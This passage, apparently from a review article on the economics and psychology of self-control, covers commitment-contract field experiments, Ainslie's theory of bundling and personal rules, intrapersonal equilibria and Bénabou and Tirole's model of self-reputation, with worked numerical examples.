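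*A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) makes the conflict explicit by splitting the agent into a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves that care only about the present. The long-run self can change what a short-run self wants, but only at a cost, so it too would sometimes rather remove the temptation. The simplest version of the model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, but Fudenberg and Levine argue that the axioms need loosening to explain why people find temptation harder to resist when they have something else on their minds. In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) instead attribute precommitment to several decision systems in the brain, each with its own discount rate.

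In an experiment by Séverine Toussaert, only a third of the participants were fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control, as Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) report in *Who Chooses Commitment?*. The experiments in *Conquering the inner couch potato* offered people a small reward at once or a larger one that required effort or waiting. Participants seldom gave up on the larger reward after choosing it, and they precommitted more often when it was more attractive relative to the small one. This suggests they precommitted to make a good option more appealing, not to protect themselves from failures of willpower. But these participants had little to guard against because they rarely gave up, so the experiments are weaker evidence about people who do.

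### Field experiments with binding contracts

In the best-known field experiment, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered clients of a bank in the Philippines an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or a savings total that the client had chosen. Of those who received the offer, 28% opened an account. After a year, average bank savings had risen by about 80% relative to the control group. That average includes everyone who received the offer, so the increase isn't simply a result of good savers choosing the account. But John (2018) points out in *When Commitment Fails* that half of those who opened the account never made another deposit, and that only 6 of the 62 clients who chose a savings total reached it within a year.

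In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a harsher contract. A smoker paid money into an account and lost it all if a nicotine test six months later was positive. Only 11% signed up, but the offer raised the rate of quitting by 3 percentage points among everyone who received it. If the offer had no effect on those who declined, it made those who signed about 27 percentage points more likely to quit. Still, 66% of those who signed failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos.

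In 2002 Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let students set binding deadlines for their essays, and 68% chose to do so, although they could have left everything until the end of the course. In a second study, on proofreading, people who set their own deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines. However, Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman later found that students were keen to set themselves deadlines but were no more likely to finish their tasks as a result.

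The results for health are mixed. In a study by Heather Royer and colleagues, 63% of gym members who staked money on visiting at least once every 14 days succeeded. A review of commitment and weight loss found three usable trials, with 409 participants in total, in which the average extra loss was 1.5 kg in the short term. In a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, published by Laura Derksen and colleagues in 2025, many of the men who staked a deposit on getting tested lost the money. Ordinary clinic appointments, without a deposit, raised testing rates.

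### Why so few people buy commitment

These experiments show that some people will bind themselves if an economist offers them a contract. But such contracts are rare outside experiments, and Laibson observes that few have appeared without the help of behavioural economists or their students. For example, two economists and a student founded stickK.

Laibson's explanation uses the example of a job that takes an hour. The cost of that hour varies from day to day between $0 and $40, with an average of $20, and each day of delay costs $5. The agent has β = 0.7 and knows it. It can commit in advance to doing the job on the first day, or leave its later selves free to decide each day.

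With these numbers, the deadline has an expected cost of $20, because the agent must do the job on the first day even if that day is a bad one. Without the deadline, its later selves do the job as soon as the cost falls below about $14.70. They wait too long, but they also avoid the worst days, and the expected total cost is about $16, including the cost of delay. An agent with no present bias would wait for a cost below $20 and would pay $15 on average. Procrastination therefore costs the present-biased agent only about $1, and the deadline would raise its expected cost by about another $4.

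Commitment is worth more when the cost of the job varies less, because the agent then gains little from choosing its day. Even then, partial naivety reduces demand, because an agent that expects its β to be 0.85 underestimates how long it will procrastinate and so sees less need for a deadline. Charging for the contract reduces demand even more. At a price of $5, including the trouble of setting the contract up, a fully sophisticated agent would buy it only if the cost of the job hardly varied or if both the variation and the cost of delay were very large.

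The calculation depends on the task, and Laibson accepts that commitment could be worth much more in other settings. Some people will also pay for it. Frank Schilbach offered people in India a choice between ordinary payments and payments that depended on passing an alcohol test. When choosing the test cost them nothing, 49% chose it, and 32% still did when it meant giving up money. The difference from Laibson's example is not surprising, since heavy drinking is likely to do more damage than doing a chore a few days late.

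People may also commit themselves without intending to. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson suggests that even naive people may join organisations that restrict their choices, because they see that past members did well. They don't need to understand why the restrictions helped.

### Penalties that are too weak

John's own experiment in the Philippines suggests that partial naivety both causes people to miss out on useful contracts and leads them into harmful ones. She visited 913 people in low-income areas, helped each make a savings plan for an expense such as school fees, and gave them an ordinary account containing 100 pesos. She then offered half of them a contract to make fixed weekly or fortnightly deposits. Those who signed chose their own penalty for defaulting, which would go to charity. Another quarter could choose an account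 like the one Ashraf and her colleagues had studied, which blocked withdrawals but didn't require deposits. The rest formed the control group.

Only 27% accepted the deposit contract, compared with 42% for the blocked account, but the deposit contract raised savings much more. By the date of the planned expense, the group offered the deposit contract had average bank savings 429 pesos (about $10) higher than the control group, and the group offered the blocked account had savings 148 pesos higher. The control group saved 27 pesos on average.

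Yet 55% of those who signed the deposit contract defaulted, and they paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, or about a day's wage. John thinks many of them chose penalties too small to change their behaviour, like the penalty of 11 in the example above. She doubts that bad luck explains the defaults, because misfortunes would strike throughout the savings period, whereas most people either completed their plan or stopped immediately after opening the account.

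John's survey measures support this. People who were both present-biased and aware of their temptations were less likely to sign, and when they did sign they chose larger penalties and defaulted less. In her model, someone who fully understands their bias either chooses a penalty that works or declines. Someone who slightly underestimates it thinks a small penalty will be enough, so the contract looks cheap and they sign. This explanation fits the data but depends on an indirect measure of self-knowledge. John also considers other explanations, including excessive optimism about income and pressure from the people selling the accounts.

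A default doesn't prove that a contract did harm, because the person may have saved more than usual before giving up. Such extra saving is unlikely to have helped many of John's defaulters, since more than half of them stopped as soon as they had opened the account.

### Contracts that people choose by mistake

Carrera and colleagues question whether signing such a contract shows a wish for self-control. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 with no conditions and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. Nobody could earn more by choosing the conditional payment, yet 64% chose it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16. The 12-visit contract also raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among people randomly assigned to it.

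But Carrera and colleagues also offered members $80 on condition that they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. It is hard to see how both could help the same person with the same weakness. The researchers suggest that some people misjudge what a contract is worth, and some like to say yes to an offer. Even unbiased mistakes can inflate demand. If 5% of people want a contract but 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% will sign.

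The researchers needed another way to measure how much people wanted to change, so they asked how much members would pay to receive a bonus for each visit. A person who expects to go 8 times and has no self-control problem should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she must value the extra visits that the bonus would lead her to make. On average, members valued these visits at between $1.78 and $3.00 each. They did want to exercise more, but those who wanted it most were no more likely to sign a contract. Someone who expects to miss a target has good reason to refuse a penalty for missing it, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers told members that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would go.

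From these choices, the researchers estimated an average β of 0.55, while members expected theirs to be 0.84. They calculated that the people who signed lost the equivalent of $7.91 each on the 8-visit contract, $18.69 on the 12-visit contract and $10.51 on the 16-visit contract. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others put off going until late in the month, then crowded in more visits than were worth making. These loss estimates depend on the researchers' model, but it correctly predicted how people would respond to the contracts, even though those responses had not been used to estimate it.

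A payment for each visit gives people the same incentive to exercise on each day of the month and never penalizes them for trying. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the best payment would be $7.54 a visit, and that a smaller payment to everyone, set to increase exercise as much as the contracts did, would do much more good. But somebody else has to provide the money, so a subsidy doesn't help an agent that has to manage its later selves alone.

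## Making one choice stand for many: bundling and self-prediction

An agent with nobody to bind it may still wait for LL if it will face the same choice many times. A dieter knows that one dessert would make no visible difference to her weight, so refusing it makes sense only if she somehow counts the later desserts as well. Ainslie and Monterosso, in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*, trace this idea back to Aristotle, who blamed a lack of self-control on choosing by "particulars" instead of "universals".

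Ainslie's theory tries to explain how choosing by category could help an agent that always does whatever it values most at the time. He argues that the agent can prefer LL when it considers a series of choices together, even though it prefers SS in each choice when it comes. He also argues that the agent has a reason to treat today's choice as if it decided the whole series, because today's choice is evidence of how it will choose later.

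### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the agent faces the 60/100 choice every three days, again with k = 1. The table gives each reward's value when the first SS is due.

| Choice | Value of SS | Value of LL | Total if always SS | Total if always LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Day 3 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Day 6 | 8.6 | 12.5 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Day 9 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 89.6 | 91.6 |

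Today SS is ahead by 10. In the three later pairs, both rewards are still far enough away that the agent prefers LL, by 5.0, 3.9 and 3.1. Those leads add up to 12.0, which is more than 10, so an agent that had to make one choice for all four occasions would wait every time, even with the first SS available immediately. Ainslie calls this effect bundling. The calculation assumes that the discounted values of several rewards add up, which experiments on people and animals broadly support.

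Bundling doesn't change which reward an exponential agent prefers. Each LL in the series is worth 100δ/60 times as much as the SS it is paired with, so the totals have the same ratio. With δ = 0.5, the agent prefers SS by 60 to 50 in a single choice and by 68.6 to 57.1 in a series of four.

### Does bundling need a hyperbola?

Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses bundling to argue against β-δ discounting. He thinks β-δ discounting predicts the bundling effect so weakly that it nearly contradicts it, which is too strong as a general claim. An agent with β = 0.55 and δ = 1 prefers SS by 60 to 55 in a single choice, but prefers LL by 110 to 93 in a series of two. It needs a shorter series to switch to LL than the hyperbolic agent does, because with δ = 1 every delayed reward is discounted by the same factor, however distant it is.

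Ainslie's argument works better when δ is low. In the next table, β varies with δ so that LL is always worth 50 when SS is immediate, the same value it has for the hyperbolic agent. SS therefore starts out worth 10 more than LL in every row.

| δ per day | β | Most that later choices can add to LL's side | Choices needed to favour LL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | no limit | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 44.8 | 2 |
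| 0.8 | 0.63 | 13.1 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 3.7 | no number is enough |

With δ = 0.7, rewards more than a week away are worth so little that even an endless series can't overcome the lead of 10. In Ainslie's own example, which is of this kind, a reward of 10 is worth 1 at a delay of ten days, and more rewards of the same size follow at ten-day intervals. Ten days before the first reward, a series of ten is worth 3.08 to a hyperbolic agent but only 1.11 to an exponential one.

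In a footnote, Ainslie concedes that a β-δ agent that already discounted distant rewards gently could bundle its choices too, but he thinks this assumes the patience that a theory of self-control should explain. A child with a steep hyperbolic discount curve still values remote rewards enough to gain by learning to bundle. Ainslie also uses bundling to explain how adults who choose consistently learned to compensate for such a curve, and he suggests that they may even adopt a rule of discounting money at a constant rate.

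This argument is about how patience develops, so it depends on the disputed evidence about children and animals. Either formula is adequate for an adult whose δ is close to 1.

### The plan that beats both series

The agent can choose only for today, not for all four occasions. Taking SS today and LL on the other three would be worth 60 + 41.6 = 101.6, compared with 91.6 for always waiting. Someone facing a temptation can usually tell herself that next week will be different.

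Three days later the agent faces the same comparison, and the same plan looks best again. If it chooses this way each time, it will always take SS and end up with the series it values least of the three, at 89.6. Resolving to wait in future can't prevent this by itself, because each temporal self can make the resolution and leave the next one to carry it out.

The agent's knowledge of its own record might prevent this. Ainslie and Monterosso argue that the best predictor of how a person will handle a future temptation is how she handles a similar one now. If so, taking SS today also lowers the agent's expectation of getting LL later. They make the argument in words, but a little algebra shows how strongly today's choice has to predict later ones.

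Let p be the chance that the agent will wait on each later occasion if it waits today, and let q be the chance that it will do so if it yields today. The three later choices are worth 41.6 if it waits each time and 29.6 if it yields each time. Today's two options are therefore worth

waiting: 50 + 41.6p + 29.6(1 − p)

yielding: 60 + 41.6q + 29.6(1 − q)

Waiting is at least as good when 12.0(p − q) ≥ 10, so p − q must be at least about 0.83. This condition is demanding. The agent would have to believe, for example, that it has a 90% chance of waiting on later occasions if it waits now, and only a 5% chance if it doesn't.

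A longer series makes the condition easier to meet. With seven choices, the later ones are worth 18.5 more if the agent waits than if it yields, so p − q need only be 0.54. With thirty choices, it need only be 0.27. The required difference keeps falling towards zero as the series grows, but more and more slowly because more distant choices add less.

The series must also have no end that the agent can foresee, a condition that smokers and dieters usually meet because they seldom know which temptation will be their last. When only three choices are left, waiting on the later two adds just 8.9, less than the 10 the agent gives up by waiting today, so it will yield whatever it believes about itself. An agent that knew when the series would end would therefore know that it would yield on the last three occasions. Waiting on the occasion before those could not improve its prospects, so it would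 yield then too, and by the same reasoning on every earlier occasion, as happened with the growing prize in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example. Four choices are enough to show how the values add up, but an agent that was certain there were only four, and could reason this far ahead, would not wait for any of them.

### The smoker and the angel

The condition depends on the difference between p and q, so an agent's general confidence in itself does not help it wait. An agent that is 95% sure it will wait in future, whatever it does today, will yield today, and so will one that is 95% sure it will yield in future. A thought experiment called Monterosso's problem, after the psychologist John Monterosso, illustrates this.

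Ainslie and Monterosso observe that, to a smoker trying to quit, abstaining seems worth the effort only while her future smoking is in doubt. Suppose she craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that from tomorrow she is destined to smoke a pack a day. Refusing the cigarette now seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, refusing seems unnecessary, because one cigarette will do her little harm.

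The 60/100 choice gives the same result. If the later choices are certain to be LL, the agent gets 101.6 by yielding today and 91.6 by waiting. If they are certain to be SS, it gets 89.6 by yielding and 79.6 by waiting. In both cases p equals q, and yielding is better by 10.

Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that abstaining today matters as a precedent, since it can't matter through any physical effect on later choices. But the angel's announcement rules out physical effects as well as precedents. A cigarette today might strengthen tomorrow's craving. That is an ordinary reason to refuse it, and it would also disappear if tomorrow's smoking were already settled. To isolate the value of a precedent, we would need a smoker whose cigarette had no effect on later cravings but was still evidence of what she would do later. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be rational for her to abstain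 because of that evidence alone.

### A prisoner's dilemma among temporal selves

The same four totals, all of them values for today's self, show why Ainslie compares an agent's successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | Later selves wait | Later selves yield |
|---|---|---|
| Today's self waits | 91.6 | 79.6 |
| Today's self yields | 101.6 | 89.6 |

In the original prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get longer sentences if they both inform than if they both keep quiet. Similarly, today's self gains 10 by yielding, whatever the later selves do, but it prefers every self waiting to every self yielding. The next self faces the same payoffs three days later.

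Two people who expect to play this game many times can cooperate because each fears that one betrayal will lead to another. They don't need an authority to enforce their agreement, and they don't even need to discuss it. Ainslie's favourite example is nations avoiding the use of nuclear weapons for fear that nuclear war will become general. Economists call such an arrangement a self-enforcing contract.

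Temporal selves can't retaliate in this way. By the time a later self could punish today's self for yielding, today's self is gone, and the later self would gain nothing from punishing it. Ainslie replies that a loss of confidence has the same effect. After a lapse, a later self expects its successors to yield, so its own restraint seems likely to be wasted, and it yields for its own benefit. His example is a recovering alcoholic who refuses a single drink because she is afraid of losing her belief that she will stay sober, not because she fears revenge from a future self. Without that belief, she has little reason not to get drunk now.

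The comparison applies only where the selves want different things. Ainslie (2009), in *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, describes a habit of putting work by his front door the day before he takes it to the office. If he does this only so that he can find it in a hurry, his earlier and later selves want the same thing, and he can drop the habit once he thinks of a better reminder. If he does it to stop himself from putting the work off, skipping it once sets a precedent. Ainslie thinks people can often feel the difference, because they are uneasy about dropping the second kind of habit even when they have a convenient reason.

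### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The agent estimates p and q partly from what it thinks it is about to do, so the rewards and the discount rate alone don't determine them. Ainslie calls this process recursive self-prediction. The agent forecasts its choices, the forecast changes what it stands to lose by yielding, and that changes the forecast.

Ainslie illustrates this with a dieter who faces a tempting food. At first she guesses that she will resist. This makes her more confident that her diet will succeed, so she has more to lose by eating. Then she thinks of a loophole. If she uses it, she might later decide that she was fooling herself, and this possibility makes her less confident in the diet. She now has less to lose, so the food is harder to resist. The two options may end up so close in value that a trivial consideration determines her choice.

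In the seven-choice series, if the dieter puts p at 0.9 and q at 0.1, waiting improves her later prospects by 14.8, more than the 10 she gives up, so she waits. But if a bad month leaves her with little trust in herself even when she resists, p might fall to 0.5. Waiting then improves her prospects by only 7.4, and she yields, although the food and her discount curve haven't changed. Yielding also confirms her low opinion of herself, so a lapse can lead to more lapses even if the temptation stays the same.

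This means that no one can predict her choice from the rewards alone. Ainslie accepts this consequence of his theory, and he suggests that it explains why people feel that their choices are free. Even someone who knew all her own motives couldn't be sure what she would do until she had worked through her forecasts. But this unpredictability also makes the theory hard to test. Almost any choice is consistent with some values of p and q, so a researcher needs separate evidence of what people expect of themselves. Ainslie says that controlled experiments can't study the process directly.

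He also uses recursive self-prediction to answer those who attribute impulses to arousal. A drinker who is only half resolved to abstain notices an urge and takes it as a sign that she might drink. Her appetite grows in preparation, which makes her more likely to drink, and so her appetite grows again. On this account, her craving comes partly from her doubt that she will abstain. Craving should be strongest in people whose resolve is weak or moderate, because someone who drinks freely is seldom left wanting a drink and someone certain of abstaining has no drink to prepare for.

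Ainslie thinks self-prediction explains sudden cravings better than simple conditioning does. In the laboratory, animals learn to respond just before food is due, but a former drinker may suddenly crave alcohol after a reminder that doesn't make a drink any easier to get. His proposal is still a hypothesis, and nobody has directly observed the process it describes.

### Personal rules and clear boundaries

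A lapse today is strong evidence about later choices only if the agent knows which later choices resemble today's and what counts as a lapse. A personal rule specifies both. "No alcohol on weekdays", for example, puts Monday's drink in the same category as Thursday's and leaves Saturday's out. If the agent breaks the rule on Monday, it has a clear reason to be less confident that it will abstain on Thursday, so q is low. A vague intention to drink less leaves q close to p, because one more glass is never clearly a failure.

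People can give a choice more weight just by regarding it as a test. As Ainslie and Monterosso point out, a choice that someone sees as a test case is better evidence of her future conduct than one she makes on a whim. The more firmly she believes that today's choice predicts later ones, the more accurate that belief becomes.

A person doesn't have to put a personal rule into words. Some of the strongest rules are beliefs about character, such as "I am not the kind of person who cheats a friend". A single lapse badly damages a belief like that, so the person has a lot to lose from it.

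A good boundary is hard to replace with another. A drinker can draw a clear line at no alcohol, but a dieter must eat something, and no daily limit stands out as the right one. If she moves the limit slightly today, she can move it again tomorrow. Ainslie thinks this explains why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually stop, while only 5% of overweight dieters keep their weight down. The comparison fits his theory but is weak evidence for it, because dieting also makes people hungrier, and their hunger doesn't fade with time the way a craving for nicotine usually does.

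He also suggests how admitting helplessness against drink, as Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to do, could strengthen their resolve. Most people who rely on willpower allow themselves occasional exceptions and hope they will still trust themselves to keep their resolutions. A member who believes she can't manage this has no safe exceptions, so she sees her whole sobriety at stake in every drink.

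### Exceptions and excuses

Like removing SS altogether, a rule without exceptions prevents the agent from responding to an emergency. A personal rule is more flexible, since the agent can decide at the time that it doesn't apply. But the agent makes this decision while facing the temptation. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve won't make her less likely to stay sober on other days. She may be right, but she could say the same about her birthday, then a friend's birthday, and eventually Saturdays.

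On this theory, whether yielding counts as an exception or an excuse depends on how the agent later judges the decision. Suppose there is a chance c that it will accept today's reason, in which case its chance of waiting in future stays at p. If it rejects the reason, it counts today's choice as a lapse, and its chance of waiting falls to q. Yielding with a reason therefore lowers the agent's forecast chance of waiting by (1 − c)(p − q) on average, compared with p − q if it yields without one. In the seven-choice series with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the agent will yield if c is above about one in three, so it can yield for a reason that it will probably reject later.

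A reason for making an exception is safer for the rule if it is rare and the agent can't produce it at will, like a family funeral rather than a tiring day at work. An agent that accepts tiredness as a reason today should expect to accept it next week too, so it has to count those later occasions as SS choices even if it never admits to a lapse.

Odysseus left such judgements to his sailors by telling them in advance to ignore him. An agent with only a personal rule has to judge itself, and has a strong motive to judge badly. Ainslie and Monterosso point out that both its short-range and its long-range interests may favour overlooking a lapse, because it wants to carry on undisturbed now and to preserve the confidence that helps it resist temptation later. They compare it to a country that has threatened to go to war under certain conditions and would rather not notice when those conditions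 arise. This might explain why money disappears despite a strict budget, and why people who are sure they eat very little gain weight.

If a lapse is too obvious to overlook, a person can limit the damage by deciding it belongs to a special category. She may conclude that she can't control her temper with incompetent clerks, or can't stop eating doughnuts once she has started. This protects her confidence in the rest of her rules, but inside the new category she expects to fail whatever she does. Both p and q are close to zero there, so she has no reason to resist, and the urge may start to feel automatic.

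Personal rules can also do harm when people keep them. Rules work best on things that are easy to count, so a spending limit is easier to enforce than a rule about getting enough rest or enjoying friends' company. A person may keep the countable rule at the expense of something she values more. Ainslie and Monterosso mention misers, and people who avoid every risk because any exception would feel like the start of a collapse. They suggest that an occasional binge may serve the long-range interests of someone whose rules are too strict, by giving her a temporary escape from them. A hyperbolic agent with strong willpower may therefore do worse than an exponential agent, which needs no personal rules.

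### Is anyone really bargaining?

We can accept the arithmetic above and still doubt that it describes a bargain. In an ordinary bargain, each side can help the other or refuse to. Today's self can help or harm later selves, but they can't reward or punish it. On this view, the second player in the prisoner's dilemma is only the agent's forecast of its own behaviour, and the condition on p − q requires only that the agent make this forecast and take it into account.

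Ainslie replies that people can also bargain tacitly, with each side treating what the other does as a precedent, and that fear of losing confidence can take the place of punishment. Ainslie and Gault (1997), in *Intention isn't indivisible*, also deny that the model requires separate parts interacting inside a person. They were answering Howard Rachlin, who explained self-control as a preference for whole patterns of behaviour over single acts. They argued that his account fails to predict some features of ordinary self-control that the bargaining model explains.

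The term "bargaining" captures a motive that "prediction" leaves out. A dieter has a reason to look for loopholes, by redrawing her boundaries or overlooking a lapse, while a person forecasting the weather does not. But a single agent with changing preferences and a tendency to deceive itself would behave the same way. Ainslie's reply therefore justifies "bargaining" as a description of the conflict, but the word is a metaphor when applied to how the agreement is enforced, since no later self ever does anything to enforce it against an earlier one.

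In *Shaping your past selves*, Peijnenburg suggests that later selves have more influence than this allows. She proposes that an act can shape past behaviour as well as set a precedent for future behaviour, and that this further reduces the unwanted effects of hyperbolic discounting. For example, a smoker who didn't smoke last week may see that week as the beginning of her life as a non-smoker or as a short break, depending on what she does today. If she cares which it was, she has another reason to resist. She still cannot change what she did last week, so today's choice has more at stake but does not become an exchange.

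Jamison and Wegener (2010) go much further and treat future selves as literally other agents. They argue that choosing between rewards at different times involves implicitly predicting what one will do later, and that this is like predicting what other people will do. They think brain-imaging studies appear to confirm the similarity, but propose further studies to test it. If they are right, society might have reason to protect a person's future selves from her present one, as it protects other people from her.

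Similar brain activity is weak support for the strong claim that future selves are other agents. Someone could use the same mental skills to predict her own actions and her sister's without being two people, just as she could use the same skills to add up her own bills and her sister's. And even if future selves were the separate parties that a bargain needs, they couldn't reward or punish a self that had already gone, so they would have nothing to bargain with.

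Another criticism is that the theory takes certain mental abilities for granted. Ainslie describes willpower as growing out of competition between rewards, with no separate faculty of reason in charge. Stanovich (2005), in *On the coexistence of cognitivism and intertemporal bargaining*, replies that bundling is itself a form of reasoning. The agent has to represent today's dessert as one of a class and keep that representation separate from the actual dessert. Stanovich attributes this ability to the analytic system, which many psychologists distinguish from faster, more automatic thinking.

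Ainslie can accept much of this, since he and Monterosso describe recognizing test cases as a basic "executive function". But it limits what animal experiments can show about his theory. Rats become more patient when an experimenter makes one choice determine the rewards for several trials, which suggests they can add up a series of rewards. They don't have to see one choice as evidence about the next, because the experimenter has already linked the trials. Ainslie presumes that only people can link their choices for themselves.

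## Personal rules as equilibria and as reputation with oneself

Ainslie's theory works only if a lapse today makes later lapses more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, find him "elusive" about why this would happen. Economists have offered two explanations. In one, the agent expects to give up on a rule after breaking it, and this expectation is self-fulfilling. In the other, Bénabou and Tirole's own, the agent doesn't fully know how much willpower it has, and a lapse is evidence about that.

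### Abstain, or indulge for good

Suppose an agent can indulge in every period, gaining b immediately and losing c one period later. The agent discounts with β and δ, and there is no last period. If b is greater than βδc, each self is tempted to indulge. If b is also less than δc, each self wants all later selves to abstain.

The agent adopts a rule: abstain as long as you have always abstained, and otherwise indulge in every period. Keeping the rule for ever is worth 0. If today's self breaks it, that self gains b − βδc, but every later self will then indulge too. Today's self values an indulgence t periods from now at βδ^t(b − δc), which is negative. Over all later periods these losses add up to [βδ/(1 − δ)](δc − b), so today's self keeps the rule if

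b − βδc ≤ [βδ/(1 − δ)](δc − b)

The table takes b = 1, c = 1.5 and β = 0.6.

| δ | Gain from indulging today | Loss from all later indulgence | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1.89 | holds |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.07 | fails |

With δ = 0.7, today's self cares less about later periods and also sees hardly any harm in later indulgence, since δc is 1.05, barely more than the benefit of 1. The rule holds if δ is at least about 0.77.

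The punishment needs no enforcer, because after a lapse each self expects all later selves to indulge no matter what it does, and so gains by indulging too. The rule and its punishment together are therefore an intrapersonal equilibrium, with p equal to 1 and q equal to 0. The lapse doesn't change the agent's tastes or teach it anything about itself. Past conduct matters because keeping the rule and indulging are both stable, and every self uses the record to choose between them.

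### Last periods, rival rules and fresh starts

The rule fails if the agent knows which period is the last, just as bundling does. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013) use rules of this kind in *Poverty and Self-Control*. They accept that human lives are finite and mention several fixes, one of which is to make the end uncertain. With δ = 0.9, the rule above holds if each temptation has at least a 53% chance of being followed by another.

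A second difficulty is that many other plans are also equilibria. One is to indulge always. Another is to abstain on alternate days, with the same punishment for breaking the pattern, because a lapse on a day of abstinence gains 0.19 and loses about 0.90. A third is to indulge today and abstain from tomorrow onward, which every self likes best. The theory therefore identifies rules that could hold without predicting which one an agent will adopt.

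The punishment is also hard to believe. With δ = 0.9, the self that comes after a lapse values indulging forever at 0.19 − 1.89 = −1.70. It could instead forgive the lapse and readopt the rule, which would be worth 0 to it and which all its successors would also prefer. But if today's self expects to be forgiven, the rule no longer deters it from indulging.

Narayana Kocherlakota turned this objection into a formal test in *Reconsideration-proofness* (1996), which Nozawa (2015) explains in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*. A strategy is weakly reconsideration-proof if it is an equilibrium and gives the self about to choose the same value after every possible history. Otherwise, a self whose history left it with a worse prospect would switch to the better plan. A weakly reconsideration-proof strategy is also strongly reconsideration-proof if no other such strategy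 has a higher value.

We apply the test to four ways of responding to a lapse, again with δ = 0.9. Abstaining forever is worth 0, so a response deters today's self only if it makes lapsing worth 0 or less.

| Response to a lapse | Value of lapsing, to today's self | Value of the response, to the next self |
|---|---|---|
| Indulge for ever | −1.70 | −1.70 |
| Indulge twice more, then abstain | −0.17 | 0.001 |
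| Indulge each time 53% as much as the time before | 0 | 0 |
| Abstain at once | 0.19 | 0 |

Indulging for ever fails the test because the next self would rather abstain. The two-period binge fails because it is worth slightly more than abstaining to the self that begins it, so an agent free to reconsider would start one without waiting for a lapse.

Tapering off passes the test if the agent can indulge by degrees. Every self is then exactly as well off as if nobody had lapsed, so none would gain from a fresh start. Two of the examples that Nozawa takes from Kocherlakota have similar solutions. The agent repeats its last action in one and does half as much in the other. But a self that is indifferent between all its options has no positive reason to choose the right one. If the agent must either indulge fully or abstain, and can't leave the choice to chance, the only plan that passes is to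 indulge every time.

### Why the poor may have less to lose

Bernheim and colleagues use history-dependent rules to explain how poverty could weaken self-control. Their agent has β-δ preferences and one asset that earns a fixed return, and it can borrow against only part of its future income. They assume that rich and poor want to divide their resources over time in the same proportions, so the poor are not less patient to begin with. They then check whether any personal rule that could be an equilibrium would let the agent build up savings.

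A sufficiently patient agent can save from any starting level of wealth, while a sufficiently impatient one can't save from any. For agents in between, Bernheim and colleagues prove that some personal rule supports saving without limit above a certain level of assets. Below a second level, no rule can stop the agent from using up all its liquid wealth. Roughly, wealth matters because breaking a rule can't make a poor person much worse off, since lenders won't let her spend much of her future income, while a richer person has savings to squander. The proof is harder than this suggests, because the worst available punishment sometimes becomes milder as wealth increases.

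Under the harshest punishments in this model, the agent spends heavily for one period after a lapse and then returns to the equilibrium path that is best if we leave out β. Such a short punishment is more believable than a lifetime of overspending, though the agent must still go through with the spree.

If the theory is right, a single grant that lifts someone above the threshold could have a lasting effect. Easier credit would lower the threshold, because a lapse could then do more damage, but people who still couldn't save would end up deeper in debt. Locked accounts would help people too poor for any rule to work, but they might harm richer people, since a lapse is less frightening to someone who can't touch most of her savings. This may be another reason why few people buy commitment. Bernheim and colleagues favour accounts that stay locked until the saver reaches a target and then release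 everything, as some of the accounts in Ashraf's Philippine experiment did. Their theorem is about what rules could achieve, but it isn't evidence that wealthy people save because they follow one.

### Learning about one's own willpower

Bénabou and Tirole's model has only two periods, and the agent knows which is the last. For example, a woman hopes to stay sober over a weekend. Each morning she can start drinking or try to abstain. If she tries to abstain, she has a craving that afternoon and either resists or gives in. She does not discount Sunday relative to Saturday. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

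| What she does | What it is worth |
|---|---|
| Drinks from the morning | 40 |
| Tries, then gives in | 45 |
| Tries and holds out | 90, minus 30 for the craving |

Temptation distorts these values when she has to choose. In the morning, drinking seems worth 50 to her. In the afternoon, the craving feels like a loss of 37.5 if she has a strong will (β = 0.8) and 48 if she has a weak one (β = 0.625). Holding out gains her an extra 45, so if that day were all that mattered, she would hold out only with a strong will.

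She doesn't know at first which kind of will she has. She finds out from the craving on Saturday afternoon, but by Sunday morning she can't recall how strong the craving felt and has to judge from what she did. Bénabou and Tirole defend this assumption with evidence that people remember such feelings inaccurately. For example, patients' reports during painful medical procedures differ systematically from their later assessments. People also tend to remember their own motives too favourably.

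On Sunday morning, she believes with probability ρ that she has a strong will. Trying is worth 60ρ + 45(1 − ρ) to her, and temptation makes drinking feel worth 50, so she tries only if ρ is at least 1/3.

Now suppose that her will is in fact weak, and that she began the weekend with ρ = 1/2. On Saturday afternoon, giving in looks better than holding out by 3. But if she remembers a lapse on Sunday, she will conclude that she is weak and drink from the morning, which is worth 40. Otherwise she will try and then give in, which is worth 45. If λ is the chance that she will remember a lapse, she holds out on Saturday when

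48 − 45 ≤ λ(45 − 40)

which requires λ to be at least 0.6. Holding out doesn't raise her opinion of herself, because she would have done the same with a strong will, but it keeps ρ at 1/2. On Sunday she tries again, and in the afternoon she gives in because there is no later day to protect.

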